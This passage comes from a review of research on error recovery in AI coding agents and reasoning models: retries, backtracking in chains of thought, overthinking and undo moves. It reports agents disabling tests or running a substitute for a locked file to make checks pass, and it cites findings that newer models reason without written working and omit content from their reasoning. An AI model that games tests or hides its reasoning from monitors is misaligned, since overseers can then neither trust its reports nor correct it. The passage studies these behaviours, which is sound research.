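| Failed program and test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| Failed program, test output and request for a diagnosis | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

Compared with no retries, test output seems to help the smallest model by 12.2 points. But that figure is the sum of three effects:

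18.3 (extra attempts) − 6.1 (seeing the failed program) + 0.0 (test output) = 12.2

For the larger models, test output added 2.6 and 0.8 points over the bare notice, but neither gain was statistically significant. Verma attributes this to models staying too close to a program they have just seen. They produced a nearly identical program in 33% to 68% of retries after seeing their failed one, compared with 2% to 14% when they started afresh.

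İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, obtained a partly different result with even smaller models. The study used 290 cases in which a model had already failed a task eight times, and gave the model four more attempts under each condition. Models solved 26 cases when they saw the failed program with facts from running it, 11 when generic remarks replaced the facts, and 8 when they saw only the program. The content of the feedback therefore mattered, but models also solved 26 when they started afresh, so the facts only offset the harm of showing the failed program. The numbers are small, and generic remarks did better than facts in a small separate sample.

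Feedback may work better without the failed program attached. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that small models became more likely to repeat a failed program after seeing it alongside the error. When the researchers kept the diagnosis but removed the program text, the models became less likely to repeat the program.

Short tasks and small models are a poor guide to how agents perform on real software. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 75 real Python bugs. GPT-5.4-mini failed 181 of its first attempts, and the researchers then reset the files and let it try again with different information. It fixed 29.8% of the failures on a plain retry, 39.2% when given the transcript of the failed attempt, and 37.2% when given a lesson it had written about the failure. Neither gain over a plain retry was statistically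 significant.

A follow-up added a bare notice that the previous attempt had failed:

| What the agent saw about its earlier attempt | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28% | 48% |
| Bare notice | 31% | 41% |
| Notice and lesson | 37% | 47% |
| Notice and transcript | 43% | 58% |

The notice alone made no significant difference to either model. Both models did better with the transcript than with the notice, but the difference was significant only for the smaller model. This is some evidence that the transcript's content matters, although not necessarily because it improves the diagnosis. In the main experiment, 30.9% of plain retries ended without a change to the source code, compared with 13.8% of retries with the transcript. Retries that did change the code nearly always edited the right file, whatever the agent had seen. The transcript may therefore have helped mainly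 by getting the agent to attempt a fix. Every agent also saw the test output for the original bug, so agents making a plain retry did not lack information.

Studies of robots point in the same direction. In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026), models repaired robot-control programs. Feedback written for the wrong type of failure worked about as well as feedback written for the right one (a difference of 0.8 points), but instructions with no content did worse than short, relevant advice. The review *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites an experiment in which robots succeeded on 52% of new tasks when feedback was organized by skill, such as grasping an object, and on 25% when a single report covered the whole episode.

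I think useful content in error messages and test results probably helps capable agents, but by less than comparisons against agents with no retry suggest. Studies that measure the benefit should also test agents that get a plain retry and agents that get only a bare notice that something failed.

### Repairing towards a weak or wrong test

Suppose a user asks for a function that counts the days between two dates in either order, and the only test gives the earlier date first. A function that subtracts the first date from the second will pass this test but return negative numbers when the order is reversed. Because the test passes, the agent gets no sign of the error and has no obvious reason to keep looking.

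Retries can make errors that the test misses more common. Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of being right, a 10% chance of being wrong but passing the test, and a 60% chance of failing it. If the agent keeps making independent attempts until one passes, the share of runs that end with a correct program rises from 30% to 75%, but the share that end with a hidden error also rises, from 10% to 25%. An agent that adjusts its code specifically to pass the test may do worse.

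Ye and colleagues found signs of this effect when they ran the full test suites on the successful retries. When the agent had seen the transcript or a digest of the earlier test results, 36 of 207 retries (17%) failed other tests that the reference fix passes. Only 6 of 121 (5%) failed such tests when the agent had seen nothing about the earlier attempt or only its own written lesson. The comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers chose this check after seeing their main results and some of the failures involved code formatting or timing.

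Agents often write their own tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) warns that this blurs the distinction between tests used to guide a repair and tests used to evaluate it. If an agent has misunderstood the request, its test may contain the same mistake as its code. *SWE-Touch* (2026) studied coding agents whose users had made conflicting edits to the code. Some agents removed the conflicting edit but checked their work with a test that did not cover the affected behaviour.

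One remedy is to have a different agent write the tests. In *ExecCritic* (2026), a test agent writes them without seeing the proposed fix, and the repair agent cannot change them. The system solved 72.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 11.4 percentage points more than the original agent without such tests. Some of the gain may come from training, because the researchers also trained both agents for their roles. They found that generated tests could help or harm a repair, depending on the tests' quality. Both agents can also still misread a request in the same way.

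An agent that can edit the tests may also remove the error signal without fixing the error. In Chen and colleagues' blocked tasks, some agents disabled existing tests or made the test program run a substitute for the locked source file. Similarly, when a tool returns false data, an agent can respond sensibly to it and still make things worse.

Tests can also be too strict, for example by requiring details that the task never mentioned. An agent that sees such a test fail may replace a correct solution with one that fits the test. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) looked for such tests in coding benchmarks and had a model relax them. On the flagged tasks, 61% of the patches that had failed only the evaluation tests passed the relaxed versions. Some of those patches may still be wrong, because a relaxed test can let errors through. But if many are correct, benchmarks are recording failures where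 an agent had fixed the problem.

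## Backtracking in the written reasoning of a model

A model can find an error without help from error messages or test results, while it is still reasoning and before it has taken any action. This is the easiest kind of recovery, because there is nothing to undo. Developers train reasoning models to write out a long chain of thought before they answer or act, and these chains often contain remarks such as "Wait, that's wrong" followed by a fresh attempt. Such a remark doesn't always mean that the model has corrected an error.

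### What counts as a backtrack

*How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats reasoning as a path through states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, where each state is a partial solution. An ordinary step goes from one state to the next, while a backtrack returns from sᵢ to an earlier state sⱼ so that the model can try a different next step.

In the game Countdown, for example, the player might have to combine the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32. A model might begin with 30 + 4 − 3 = 31, see that the remaining 25 doesn't help, and return to the start. It could then find (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32. The model returns to the start only in the content of its reasoning, since the abandoned attempt stays in the context.

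Researchers need a rule for spotting backtracks in written reasoning because it isn't divided into states. The rubric in *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) counts an admission of error, a deliberate restart or the discovery of a missed detail. It doesn't count a comparison of two valid approaches, or a "however" that admits no error. *AbductionBench* (2026) also counts wrong claims that the model never notices. This count is useful because a model that makes more errors has more to correct, so the number of backtracks alone is a poor measure of how well it recovers.

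### Three ways of counting

The simplest way to find backtracking is to search for words that signal it. Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, used 13 text patterns, including "Wait, no" and "Let me recalculate". They left out "Hmm" and "Actually", which often appear without any backtracking, and checked the patterns by reading more than 400 chains of thought. Word counts are easy to run and repeat, but a model can write "wait" and continue as before, or change its approach without comment. One small model first wrote comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high", but later in its training it tried one solution after another without such comments. A word count would have missed many of these later changes.

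A second method is to use another model as a judge. The judge can classify passages by their meaning, but the result depends on its instructions. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), researchers inserted the false claim that not(True) equals True into a model's reasoning. The model went on to use the correct value without mentioning the claim. The judge's instructions defined this as self-correction, but human annotators classed it as bypassing the claim. In a study of 500 items, the judge over-counted self-corrections, probably because of this instruction.

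Long chains of thought are also hard for judges to assess. Woodward and colleagues tried using a strong model to find the errors in complete chains, but the method failed on chains longer than 10,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The judge often attributed the final answer to mistakes in attempts that the reasoning model had already abandoned.

The third method tracks the answer the model currently favours, not the wording of its reasoning. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, count a backtrack when one answer leads for at least three consecutive steps and a different answer later leads for at least three and is the final answer. The method needs a fixed set of answers and a way to read the model's preference at every step. It misses corrections that leave the leading answer unchanged, and it can't distinguish noticing an error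 from finishing a calculation.

The measured frequency of backtracking depends heavily on the method used to count it. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) used GPT-4o to look for changes of strategy in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They report such changes in at most 0.25% of its chains in one part of the paper and in 4.96% in another. Woodward and colleagues searched for word patterns and found an average of 24.2 backtracks *per chain* in a small model trained on R1's reasoning. The tasks and models differ, but the gap is probably mainly because the first method counted only changes of strategy, while the second counted every small correction. Published frequencies are therefore comparable only if the researchers used the same counting rule.

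### Where backtracking comes from

Interest in backtracking grew after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek had used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many problems and training strengthens the behaviour that leads to right answers. Its report highlighted an "aha moment", when the model interrupted itself with a phrase like "Wait... let's re-evaluate" and changed its approach. This suggested that reinforcement learning could teach a model to catch its own mistakes without being shown how.

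Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, found that some models backtrack before they are trained to reason. They compared two base models, which had only learned to predict text. Qwen-2.5-3B backtracked and checked its work, while Llama-3.2-3B rarely did. Backtracking was also limited in the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, so size alone does not produce it.

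Both small models started with similarly low scores on Countdown and received the same reinforcement learning, but Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. To explain the gap, Gandhi and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviour that already appears in some successful attempts, so a model that almost never backtracks has almost no backtracking to reward.

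To test this, they first trained Llama on worked examples that contained backtracking, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama then did as well as Qwen or better. Training on examples filled with meaningless placeholder text left Llama at about 30% to 35%, so the extra length did not explain the improvement. Examples that contained backtracking but reached wrong answers worked as well as examples with right answers.

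These experiments show that examples of backtracking were enough to help Llama, but not that backtracking was necessary, because every set of examples that taught a reasoning behaviour included it. Both models were small, and the main task was a puzzle that rewards trying many combinations. Cai and colleagues trained a Qwen model by reinforcement learning on other kinds of puzzle, and it learned to solve most of them without backtracking.

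*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) looked for the origin of backtracking inside the model. When a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can add a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to these activations and see how the model's behaviour changes. The study computed a direction from the base model's activations just before a backtrack. Adding this direction to the reasoning model's activations made it backtrack, but adding it to the base model's activations did not.

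The base model therefore already represented something relevant, and the later training seems to have connected it to backtracking. The direction is also active in many other contexts, and the researchers concluded that it is not the only factor involved in backtracking.

### Training with a set number of backtracks

Cai and colleagues trained models on solutions with a chosen number of backtracks before reinforcement learning. For Countdown and Sudoku, they used a search program to find right and wrong moves, then wrote solutions that took the chosen number of wrong turns and returned from each. For ARC-1D, a set of pattern puzzles, they wrote solutions with a wrong rule followed by another attempt. The table gives the final accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B, with a dash where the researchers did not test that number of backtracks.

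| Puzzle | No backtracks | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-1D | 90.1% | 86.9% | 86.1% | 84.8% | – | – |
| Countdown | 38.9% | 69.7% | 60.8% | 32.4% | – | – |
| Sudoku | 14.4% | 0.0% | – | – | 28.9% | 0.0% |

Two other models also did best with no backtracks on ARC-1D and one on Countdown. On Sudoku, the hardest of the three puzzles, one did best with five and the other with ten. The zeros in the last row probably occurred because training became unstable, since the other two models scored at least 20% with the same numbers of backtracks. The experiment shows that examples of backtracking can greatly improve a model on some tasks and slightly harm it on others.

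Woodward and colleagues studied how training changes a model's backtracking when nobody sets the amount. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model that already backtracked often and trained two versions of it on problems in quantum field theory, one with reinforcement learning and the other by imitating correct solutions from a larger model. The original model and both trained versions then attempted each of 80 problems 100 times.

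| Average backtracks per attempt | Original model | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 24.2 | 23.9 | 14.4 |
| Correct attempts | 12.9 | 20.6 | 10.4 |
| Incorrect attempts | 31.4 | 27.7 | 19.9 |

After reinforcement learning, the model backtracked more in correct attempts and less in incorrect ones, while the total number of backtracks barely changed. Woodward and colleagues conclude that the training shifted backtracking towards problems the model could solve. Training by imitation reduced backtracking in both correct and incorrect attempts.

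Part of the shift could arise without any change in how the model backtracks. The share of correct attempts rose from about 39% to 54%, and the newly solved problems were probably harder ones that involve more backtracking. Suppose that the newly correct attempts contained 31.4 backtracks each, the original average for incorrect attempts, and that nothing else changed. The average for correct attempts would then be

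(0.39 × 12.9 + 0.15 × 31.4) / 0.54 ≈ 18

This accounts for about two thirds of the rise from 12.9 to 20.6, but not for the fall among incorrect attempts, so the training may well have had some effect on backtracking itself. Comparing attempts on the same problem before and after training would give a better estimate of that effect.

The results for imitation also give a reason not to treat the number of backtracks as a measure of ability. The model trained by imitation backtracked least but scored highest on problems like those it had trained on, at 58.4% compared with 54.1% for the model trained with reinforcement learning. On problems adapted from textbooks and lecture notes, the imitation model scored lower, at 10.1% compared with 14.4%.

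### Whether backtracking corrects errors

The most favourable evidence comes from Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that doesn't write its reasoning. It passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly before it produces a word, so Cui and Ye could read off its leading answer after every pass. When Huginn was asked what starfish are classified as, its leading answer was first "fish", then changed to the correct answer, "echinoderm".

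Huginn backtracked on 32% of 260 multiple-choice questions, and its accuracy on those was 34% higher than on the rest. In 72% of backtracks, it abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. This fits a process in which the model first picks an answer by a quick match on meaning, then overrides it after a more careful assessment.

But only 52% of the backtracks ended on the right answer, so nearly half replaced one wrong answer with another or gave up a right one. In Cui and Ye's breakdown of abandoned answers, the wrong options alone add up to 100%. Either Huginn never abandoned a right answer, which would be surprising, or the breakdown leaves those cases out. The early preference for "fish" may also have been an unfinished calculation more than an error that the model detected. It is unclear how far any of this applies to written reasoning.

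The opposing evidence comes from far more data. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro examined over a million chains of thought from small Qwen and Llama models, taken at many points during reinforcement learning. GPT-4o classified only 6.31% of them as containing a change of strategy. These changes did not become reliably helpful as training went on. The smallest model was right in 2.57% of runs with a change of strategy and 16.44% of runs without one.

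That last comparison is misleading because it pools three kinds of task. Most of the changes of strategy occurred on sliding-block puzzles, which the model almost never solved, whether or not it changed strategy. On mathematics alone, accuracy was 14.4% with a change and 32.7% without. That gap of about 18 points shrank to about 8 when the researchers compared attempts on the same problem. On crossword clues, attempts with a change were more often correct, but the difference was not statistically significant when the researchers compared attempts on the same clue.

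Even the gap of 8 points does not show that changing strategy does harm, since a model has most reason to backtrack when an attempt is already going badly. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at one problem. Six contain no error and succeed. The other four contain errors. The model backtracks in two of these, and one succeeds because of it. It doesn't backtrack in the other two, and both fail. The success rate is then 50% with backtracking (1 of 2) and 75% without (6 of 8), even though backtracking rescued one attempt and harmed none.

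Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, suggest that the timing and severity of backtracks matter. In 6,000 attempts by Qwen3-8B at competition mathematics, early, isolated repairs were often compatible with a correct answer, while incorrect attempts more often had serious backtracks clustered late in the reasoning. These late backtracks could be a sign that an attempt was already going wrong, more than a cause of the wrong answer.

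d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also forced models to reconsider. After a first answer, they ran the model again with an added prompt that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, with larger gains where the model had been most uncertain. On crossword clues it rose by less than half a point.

On the mathematics problems, the second pass turned 50,574 wrong answers into right ones and 23,500 right answers into wrong ones. The model fixed 23% of its wrong answers and spoiled 23% of its right ones. Accuracy still rose because about two thirds of the first answers were wrong. If the same rates held for a model that was right 80% of the time, reconsidering would lower its accuracy by about 14 percentage points. The main comparison also does not include a plain retry as a baseline.

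### Inserting wrong thoughts

Researchers can test correction more cleanly by inserting the same error into a model's reasoning every time and observing what the model does next. Whether an error occurs then does not depend on how hard the model finds the problem. The model may correct the error openly, follow it to a wrong conclusion, or reach the right answer while leaving the error in the text.

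Some models often reach the right answer despite leaving an error uncorrected in their written reasoning. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserted arithmetic errors into solutions to school mathematics problems. Models in the DeepSeek-R1 family reached the right answer in 55% to 78% of cases without correcting the error in their written reasoning, and corrected it openly in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, openly recovered from 42.7% of the errors in the same problems and from 81.9% in a harder set.

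The paper calls the R1 models' behaviour hidden self-correction. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* calls a similar outcome bypass, a term that doesn't assume the model detected an error. The first paper argues that its results are not explained by models ignoring the text, but readers can't tell from a right answer alone which description is correct. Either way, counting written backtracks would badly underestimate how often these models avoid the consequences of an error.

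If the scaffold keeps an agent's reasoning in the context, however, an error in that reasoning may still mislead later steps.

How often a model openly corrects itself also depends on the task. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, the judge marked open self-correction in 66.3% of cases on a sarcasm recognition task and 54.4% on movie recommendations, but in almost none on arithmetic or logical expressions. The judge tends to over-count, so the exact percentages are unreliable. The pattern is still plausible, because a model that discusses a claim in words has more chances to correct it than one that only computes the next value.

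### The self-correction blind spot

A model that fails to correct an inserted error may lack the knowledge to recognize it, or may have that knowledge but fail to use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by showing models the same error in two places. One version started the model's own answer to "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" with "The answer is 3" and let the model continue. The other put the same words in the user's message. One model left the error in its own answer but corrected the user.

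Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's output) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

One small model trained on R1's reasoning reached the right answer in 90.6% of very easy tasks when the error came from the user, and in 46.2% when the error appeared in the model's own output. Its blind spot on these tasks, the relative drop in accuracy between the two cases, was 1 − 0.462/0.906, or 49%. A value of zero means the location of the error makes no difference.

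Across 14 models without reasoning training, the average blind spot was 64.5%. The tests covered trivial questions, school mathematics with planted errors, and harder problems with real mistakes from language models. The blind spot appeared on all three, so task difficulty was not the main cause. Among commercial models, the blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

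The likely cause is the training data. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however" in datasets used to train models after their initial training. In five of the datasets for ordinary assistants, the typical example contained no such words. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. People tend to write and prefer polished answers, so the data for assistants includes few examples of a mistake being made and then corrected. When Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 samples of reasoning that included corrections, its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. The improvement carried over to mathematics, although almost none of the samples were mathematical.

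Reasoning models had a small blind spot on average, and sometimes a negative one. The 49% in the example above is an exception, and the same model's blind spot was 13% and 0.5% on the two harder sets. Models with an optional reasoning mode still had a blind spot when it was off.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training. The average accuracy of Qwen3-32B with reasoning off rose from 4.5% to 79.3%, not far below the 89.4% it achieved with reasoning on. But every answer in these tests was wrong, so they could not measure the harm of making a model doubt a right answer. The forced reconsideration described earlier turned 23% of right answers into wrong ones, which suggests that this harm can be considerable.

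Tsui also found a direction in a model's activations that distinguishes an error in the model's own output from the same error in a user's message. Shifting the activations of two small models towards the pattern for a user's message made them correct more of their own errors. The word "Wait" barely moved the activations along this direction, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of who wrote the error, because an error in the user's message also gives the model a new turn in which to reply, while an error in its own output leaves it in the middle of an answer. Tsui therefore attributes the effect to the roles in the conversation and doesn't claim that models recognize their own writing. A similar effect may help explain why some models in the previous section responded better to a tool error when a new user message repeated it.

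Tsui also took errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, then presented them as coming from the user. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors, and may have lacked the knowledge to see the rest. Moving an agent's output into a new message, or passing it to a second agent, may therefore catch some extra errors, but far fewer than the 64.5% figure suggests.

### Reasoning that is not written down

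Most of this evidence comes from small models or models released in 2025. It also depends on the models writing out enough of their reasoning to study, which is becoming less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

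In one test, AISI measured how difficult a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for the models AISI had tested earlier. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this in ordinary use.

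The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models are better at reasoning without written working when their base model predicts text more accurately, and that some changes to a model's architecture also improve this ability. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, the same general design as Huginn. If the report is correct, GPT-6 Astra may also change its preferred answer before it writes anything, but AISI's results do not show whether it does.

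If a newer model writes fewer backtracks than its predecessor, it may be making fewer errors, correcting more of them without writing the corrections down, or getting worse at noticing them. To tell these apart, an evaluator has to plant an error and check how the agent responds.

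## Measuring too little and too much backtracking

A model that can correct its errors may still backtrack at the wrong times. It may abandon a line of reasoning that would have led to the right answer, which researchers call underthinking. Or it may keep reconsidering after doing so has stopped helping, which they call overthinking. Both can make an attempt longer, so an evaluator can't tell them apart by length alone and has to know what the model had found when it changed course.

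### The underthinking score

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, proposed a score for underthinking. They gave hard mathematics and science questions to two reasoning models, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1. A language model divided each answer into "thoughts", stretches of reasoning that end when the reasoning model changes its approach, often with a word like "alternatively". Two other models judged whether each thought could lead to the right answer if pursued.

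The score uses only wrong answers. If wrong answer i contains Tᵢ tokens, and the first correct thought ends at token T̂ᵢ, the score over N wrong answers is

ξ = (1/N) ∑ (1 − T̂ᵢ / Tᵢ)

If an answer contains no correct thought, T̂ᵢ equals Tᵢ and the answer adds nothing to the score, because the model had no good idea to abandon.

In one example, QwQ had to solve a problem with two equations. In its first thought, it recognized that they described ellipses, which could have led to the answer. That thought ended at token 411, but the model went through 24 more and finished with a guess at token 7,681. This answer scores 1 − 411/7,681, or about 0.95. A wrong answer with no correct thought scores 0, so the average of the two would be about 0.47.

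More than 70% of the wrong answers contained at least one correct thought. A more accurate model can still have a higher underthinking score. On the hardest questions in one mathematics set, R1 was more accurate than QwQ (92.5% against 84.3%) but had a higher underthinking score (65.4% against 58.2%). On AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, R1 was again more accurate, but this time its score was lower (37.0% against 65.0%). A stronger model gets fewer problems wrong, so its score is based on fewer and probably harder cases, and R1's AIME score came from only eight wrong answers.

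The judges also saw the right answer, which may have made some vague early remarks look promising. In a check on 90 thoughts, the judges were about 82% accurate, but these were the final thoughts of each attempt, which are probably easier to judge than early ones.

### Discouraging changes of approach

To reduce underthinking, Wang and colleagues made it harder for a model to change its approach. A model chooses each token using a score for every candidate, called a logit, and a higher logit makes a token more likely. They subtracted 3 from the logits of words such as "alternatively" during the first 600 tokens of each thought. This makes such a word about 20 times less likely relative to other words, since e³ ≈ 20.

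| Model and test | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, with penalty | Switching words, normal | Switching words, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ, hard mathematics | 83.1% | 83.7% | 12.6 | 5.7 |
| QwQ, graduate science | 57.6% | 59.1% | 21.1 | 7.3 |
| QwQ, AIME 2024 | 38.3% | 44.1% | 16.1 | 13.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 61.4% | 64.1% | 8.2 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 73.8% | 74.8% | 13.8 | 5.7 |

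Accuracy rose in every case, but it rose most where the number of switching words fell least, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from switching less often.

Much of the fall in the underthinking score also comes from higher accuracy. For this experiment the researchers averaged the score over all attempts and counted right answers as zero, so it drops automatically when accuracy rises. QwQ's score on AIME fell from 40.6% to 35.8%. Dividing each figure by the share of wrong answers gives 65.8% before and 64.0% after, so the score for wrong answers alone hardly changed.

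R1's accuracy fell slightly, to 72.4%, when it was asked to finish each idea before moving on. Choosing the shortest of four answers was simpler than the penalty and worked better, but required more attempts. It raised QwQ's accuracy on AIME from 38.4% to 47.0% and R1's from 73.9% to 81.4%.

### Reasoning past the right answer

Overthinking has a similar measure. *DyCon* (2026) uses a judge to find the first step where the right answer appears, then divides that step's number by the total number of steps. If the answer first appears at step 10 of 40, the ratio is 0.25 and the other 30 steps may have been unnecessary, though some may have been sensible checks, because the model had no confirmation at step 10 that its answer was right.

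*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) attributes overthinking to how developers train reasoning models. If training rewards only right answers, regardless of length, extra steps carry no penalty. But they can lead a model to replace a right answer with a wrong one. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) examined such cases and found signs of genuine reconsideration in 67.5% of them.

Reducing overthinking can cause underthinking, so it makes sense to measure both. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) combines a score on easy questions, which falls if a model thinks more than it needs to, with accuracy on hard ones. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either is low. Without extended thinking, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 97.4 on the easy questions and 32.1 on the hard ones. Its combined score is 2 × 97.4 × 32.1 / (97.4 + 32.1) = 48.3, while an ordinary average would be about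 65.

### Coding agents that think instead of acting

An agent has another option, which is to act and see what happens. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, use "overthinking" for a failure to do this, when an agent relies on its own reasoning instead of getting feedback from its environment. They describe three patterns in coding agents:

- *Analysis paralysis*: the agent writes ever longer plans but carries out little of them.
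- *Rogue actions*: after an error, the agent issues several dependent actions at once without waiting for the result of the first.
- *Premature disengagement*: the agent ends the task because it predicts that its fix will work, or that nothing will, without checking.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 4,000 SWE-bench Verified runs by 19 models for these patterns on a scale from 0 to 10, without seeing whether each run had succeeded. Each extra point was associated with a success rate 7.9 percentage points lower among reasoning models and 15.9 percentage points lower among other models.

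These figures compare different models, and smaller models tended to have higher scores. The smaller models may have failed more often simply because they were less capable. Part of the correlation is also built into the scoring, because an agent that announces a fix but ends the task without applying it gets a 10, and such a run will almost certainly fail.

The score is a poor measure of backtracking. Under the judge's instructions, an agent that applies the same failed fix three times gets a 0 because it waits for feedback each time. For the same reason, the agent described earlier that kept trying to edit a read-only library would not have received a high score.

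Even so, the score was useful for choosing between runs. OpenAI's o1 solved 21.0% of the tasks for $400 at low reasoning effort and 29.1% for $1,400 at high effort. When Cuadron and colleagues ran the low-effort version twice and kept the run with the lower overthinking score, it solved 27.3% for $800. With three runs, it solved 30.3% for $1,200. These costs exclude the judge. Choosing a run at random would have solved about 21%, so the score was clearly informative, though it may have reflected unfinished work more than excessive reasoning.

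o1 had a slightly lower overthinking score at high effort (2.43) than at low effort (2.77). Using its built-in format for tool calls made a larger difference, lowering its score from 2.43 to 1.05 and raising its success rate from 29.1% to 47.7%. Cuadron and colleagues doubt that the format alone explains such a large gain, because the format helped much less on another benchmark.

### One long attempt or several short ones

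The value of backtracking also depends on what else the same computing power could be used for. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, trained small models from scratch on Countdown and hard Sudoku puzzles. Some models learned from the full records of a search program, including its wrong turns, and then made one long attempt at each puzzle. Others learned only from correct solutions and made many short, independent attempts. The researchers counted a puzzle as solved if any of these attempts was right.

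With equal computing power, independent attempts did better on Countdown and backtracking did better on Sudoku, probably because Sudoku requires many more decisions in a row. A Countdown puzzle with four numbers takes only three operations, so starting again loses little. A hard Sudoku has 50 to 60 empty cells, so starting again throws away a lot of correct work.

To test this explanation, Qin and colleagues joined pairs of Countdown puzzles so that the player had to reach one target before starting the next. The advantage of independent attempts shrank, and in some cases backtracking did better. They also made Sudoku shallower by filling in ten more cells. Backtracking's advantage shrank for the larger of two models, but the result for the smaller one was unclear.

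Long attempts also take more compute per token, because a model compares each new token with itself and all the earlier ones. An attempt of T tokens needs T(T + 1)/2 comparisons. One attempt of 4,000 tokens needs about 8 million, whereas ten attempts of 400 tokens need about 0.8 million in total. The rest of the computation grows only in proportion to the number of tokens.

Some of backtracking's disadvantage on Countdown came from the examples used in training. The search program that produced them solved only 57% of the puzzles, and the model copied its inefficient search. A model trained on shortened records, which left out one step of the search, solved 124 of 200 test puzzles, compared with 102 for the original. After reinforcement learning, the original model solved nearly 70%.

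The comparison favours independent attempts by assuming a perfect check that picks out the right answer, which is easy in Countdown but often unavailable to an agent. Attempts that change files or databases would also each need a separate copy of the environment.

### Giving agents an undo move

In the studies so far, models backtracked only in their reasoning. Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!*, let agents take back actual moves. In their test environment, Spatial-Gym, an agent draws a line across a grid one move at a time. It has to reach the exit while obeying rules such as keeping squares of different colours apart. In the basic version, the agent can't retrace its path and may get stuck, while a second version lets it undo its latest moves. Eight models attempted the same 500 puzzles in both versions.

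| Model | Solved without undo | Solved with undo | Average steps without undo | Average steps with undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 16.0% | 10.2% | 14.7 | 20.3 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 11.4% | 9.6% | 14.8 | 24.6 |
| Nemotron 49B | 11.0% | 11.2% | 18.1 | 33.4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 10.6% | 9.6% | 15.7 | 29.3 |
| R1 Distill 32B | 5.2% | 6.8% | 13.6 | 34.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.0% | 5.0% | 11.8 | 57.4 |
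| Qwen 3 0.6B | 2.7% | 3.8% | 14.4 | 20.2 |
| Magistral Small 24B | 2.6% | 5.3% | 12.8 | 45.4 |

The four weaker models all solved slightly more puzzles with undo, while three of the four stronger ones solved fewer. Kaesberg and colleagues report that the weaker models used undo heavily and the stronger ones rarely did. Magistral typically took about 2.2 steps for each step in its final path, compared with about 1.2 for GPT-OSS. Average step counts separate the two groups less clearly, since Nemotron took almost as many steps as R1 Distill.

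Undo helped every model reach the exit, but many of the paths broke the rules. GPT-OSS reached the exit in 94% of puzzles with undo and 85% without, but solved fewer of them with undo. Kaesberg and colleagues think that models used undo to find shorter paths, even though harder puzzles usually require longer ones. A program that always takes the shortest path solves 6.4% of the puzzles, so behaving more like it would help a model that solves fewer than 6.4% and harm one that solves more. This explanation fits most of the results in the table, but not Nemotron's.

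Most of the differences are small. For three of the weaker models, the gain is about five to eight puzzles, which could easily be chance. The drop for GPT-OSS, from 80 puzzles to 51, is harder to attribute to chance. The experiment shows how undo affects agents that fail most of the time with or without it, on puzzles that people solve 98% of the time.

### Separating backtracking from difficulty

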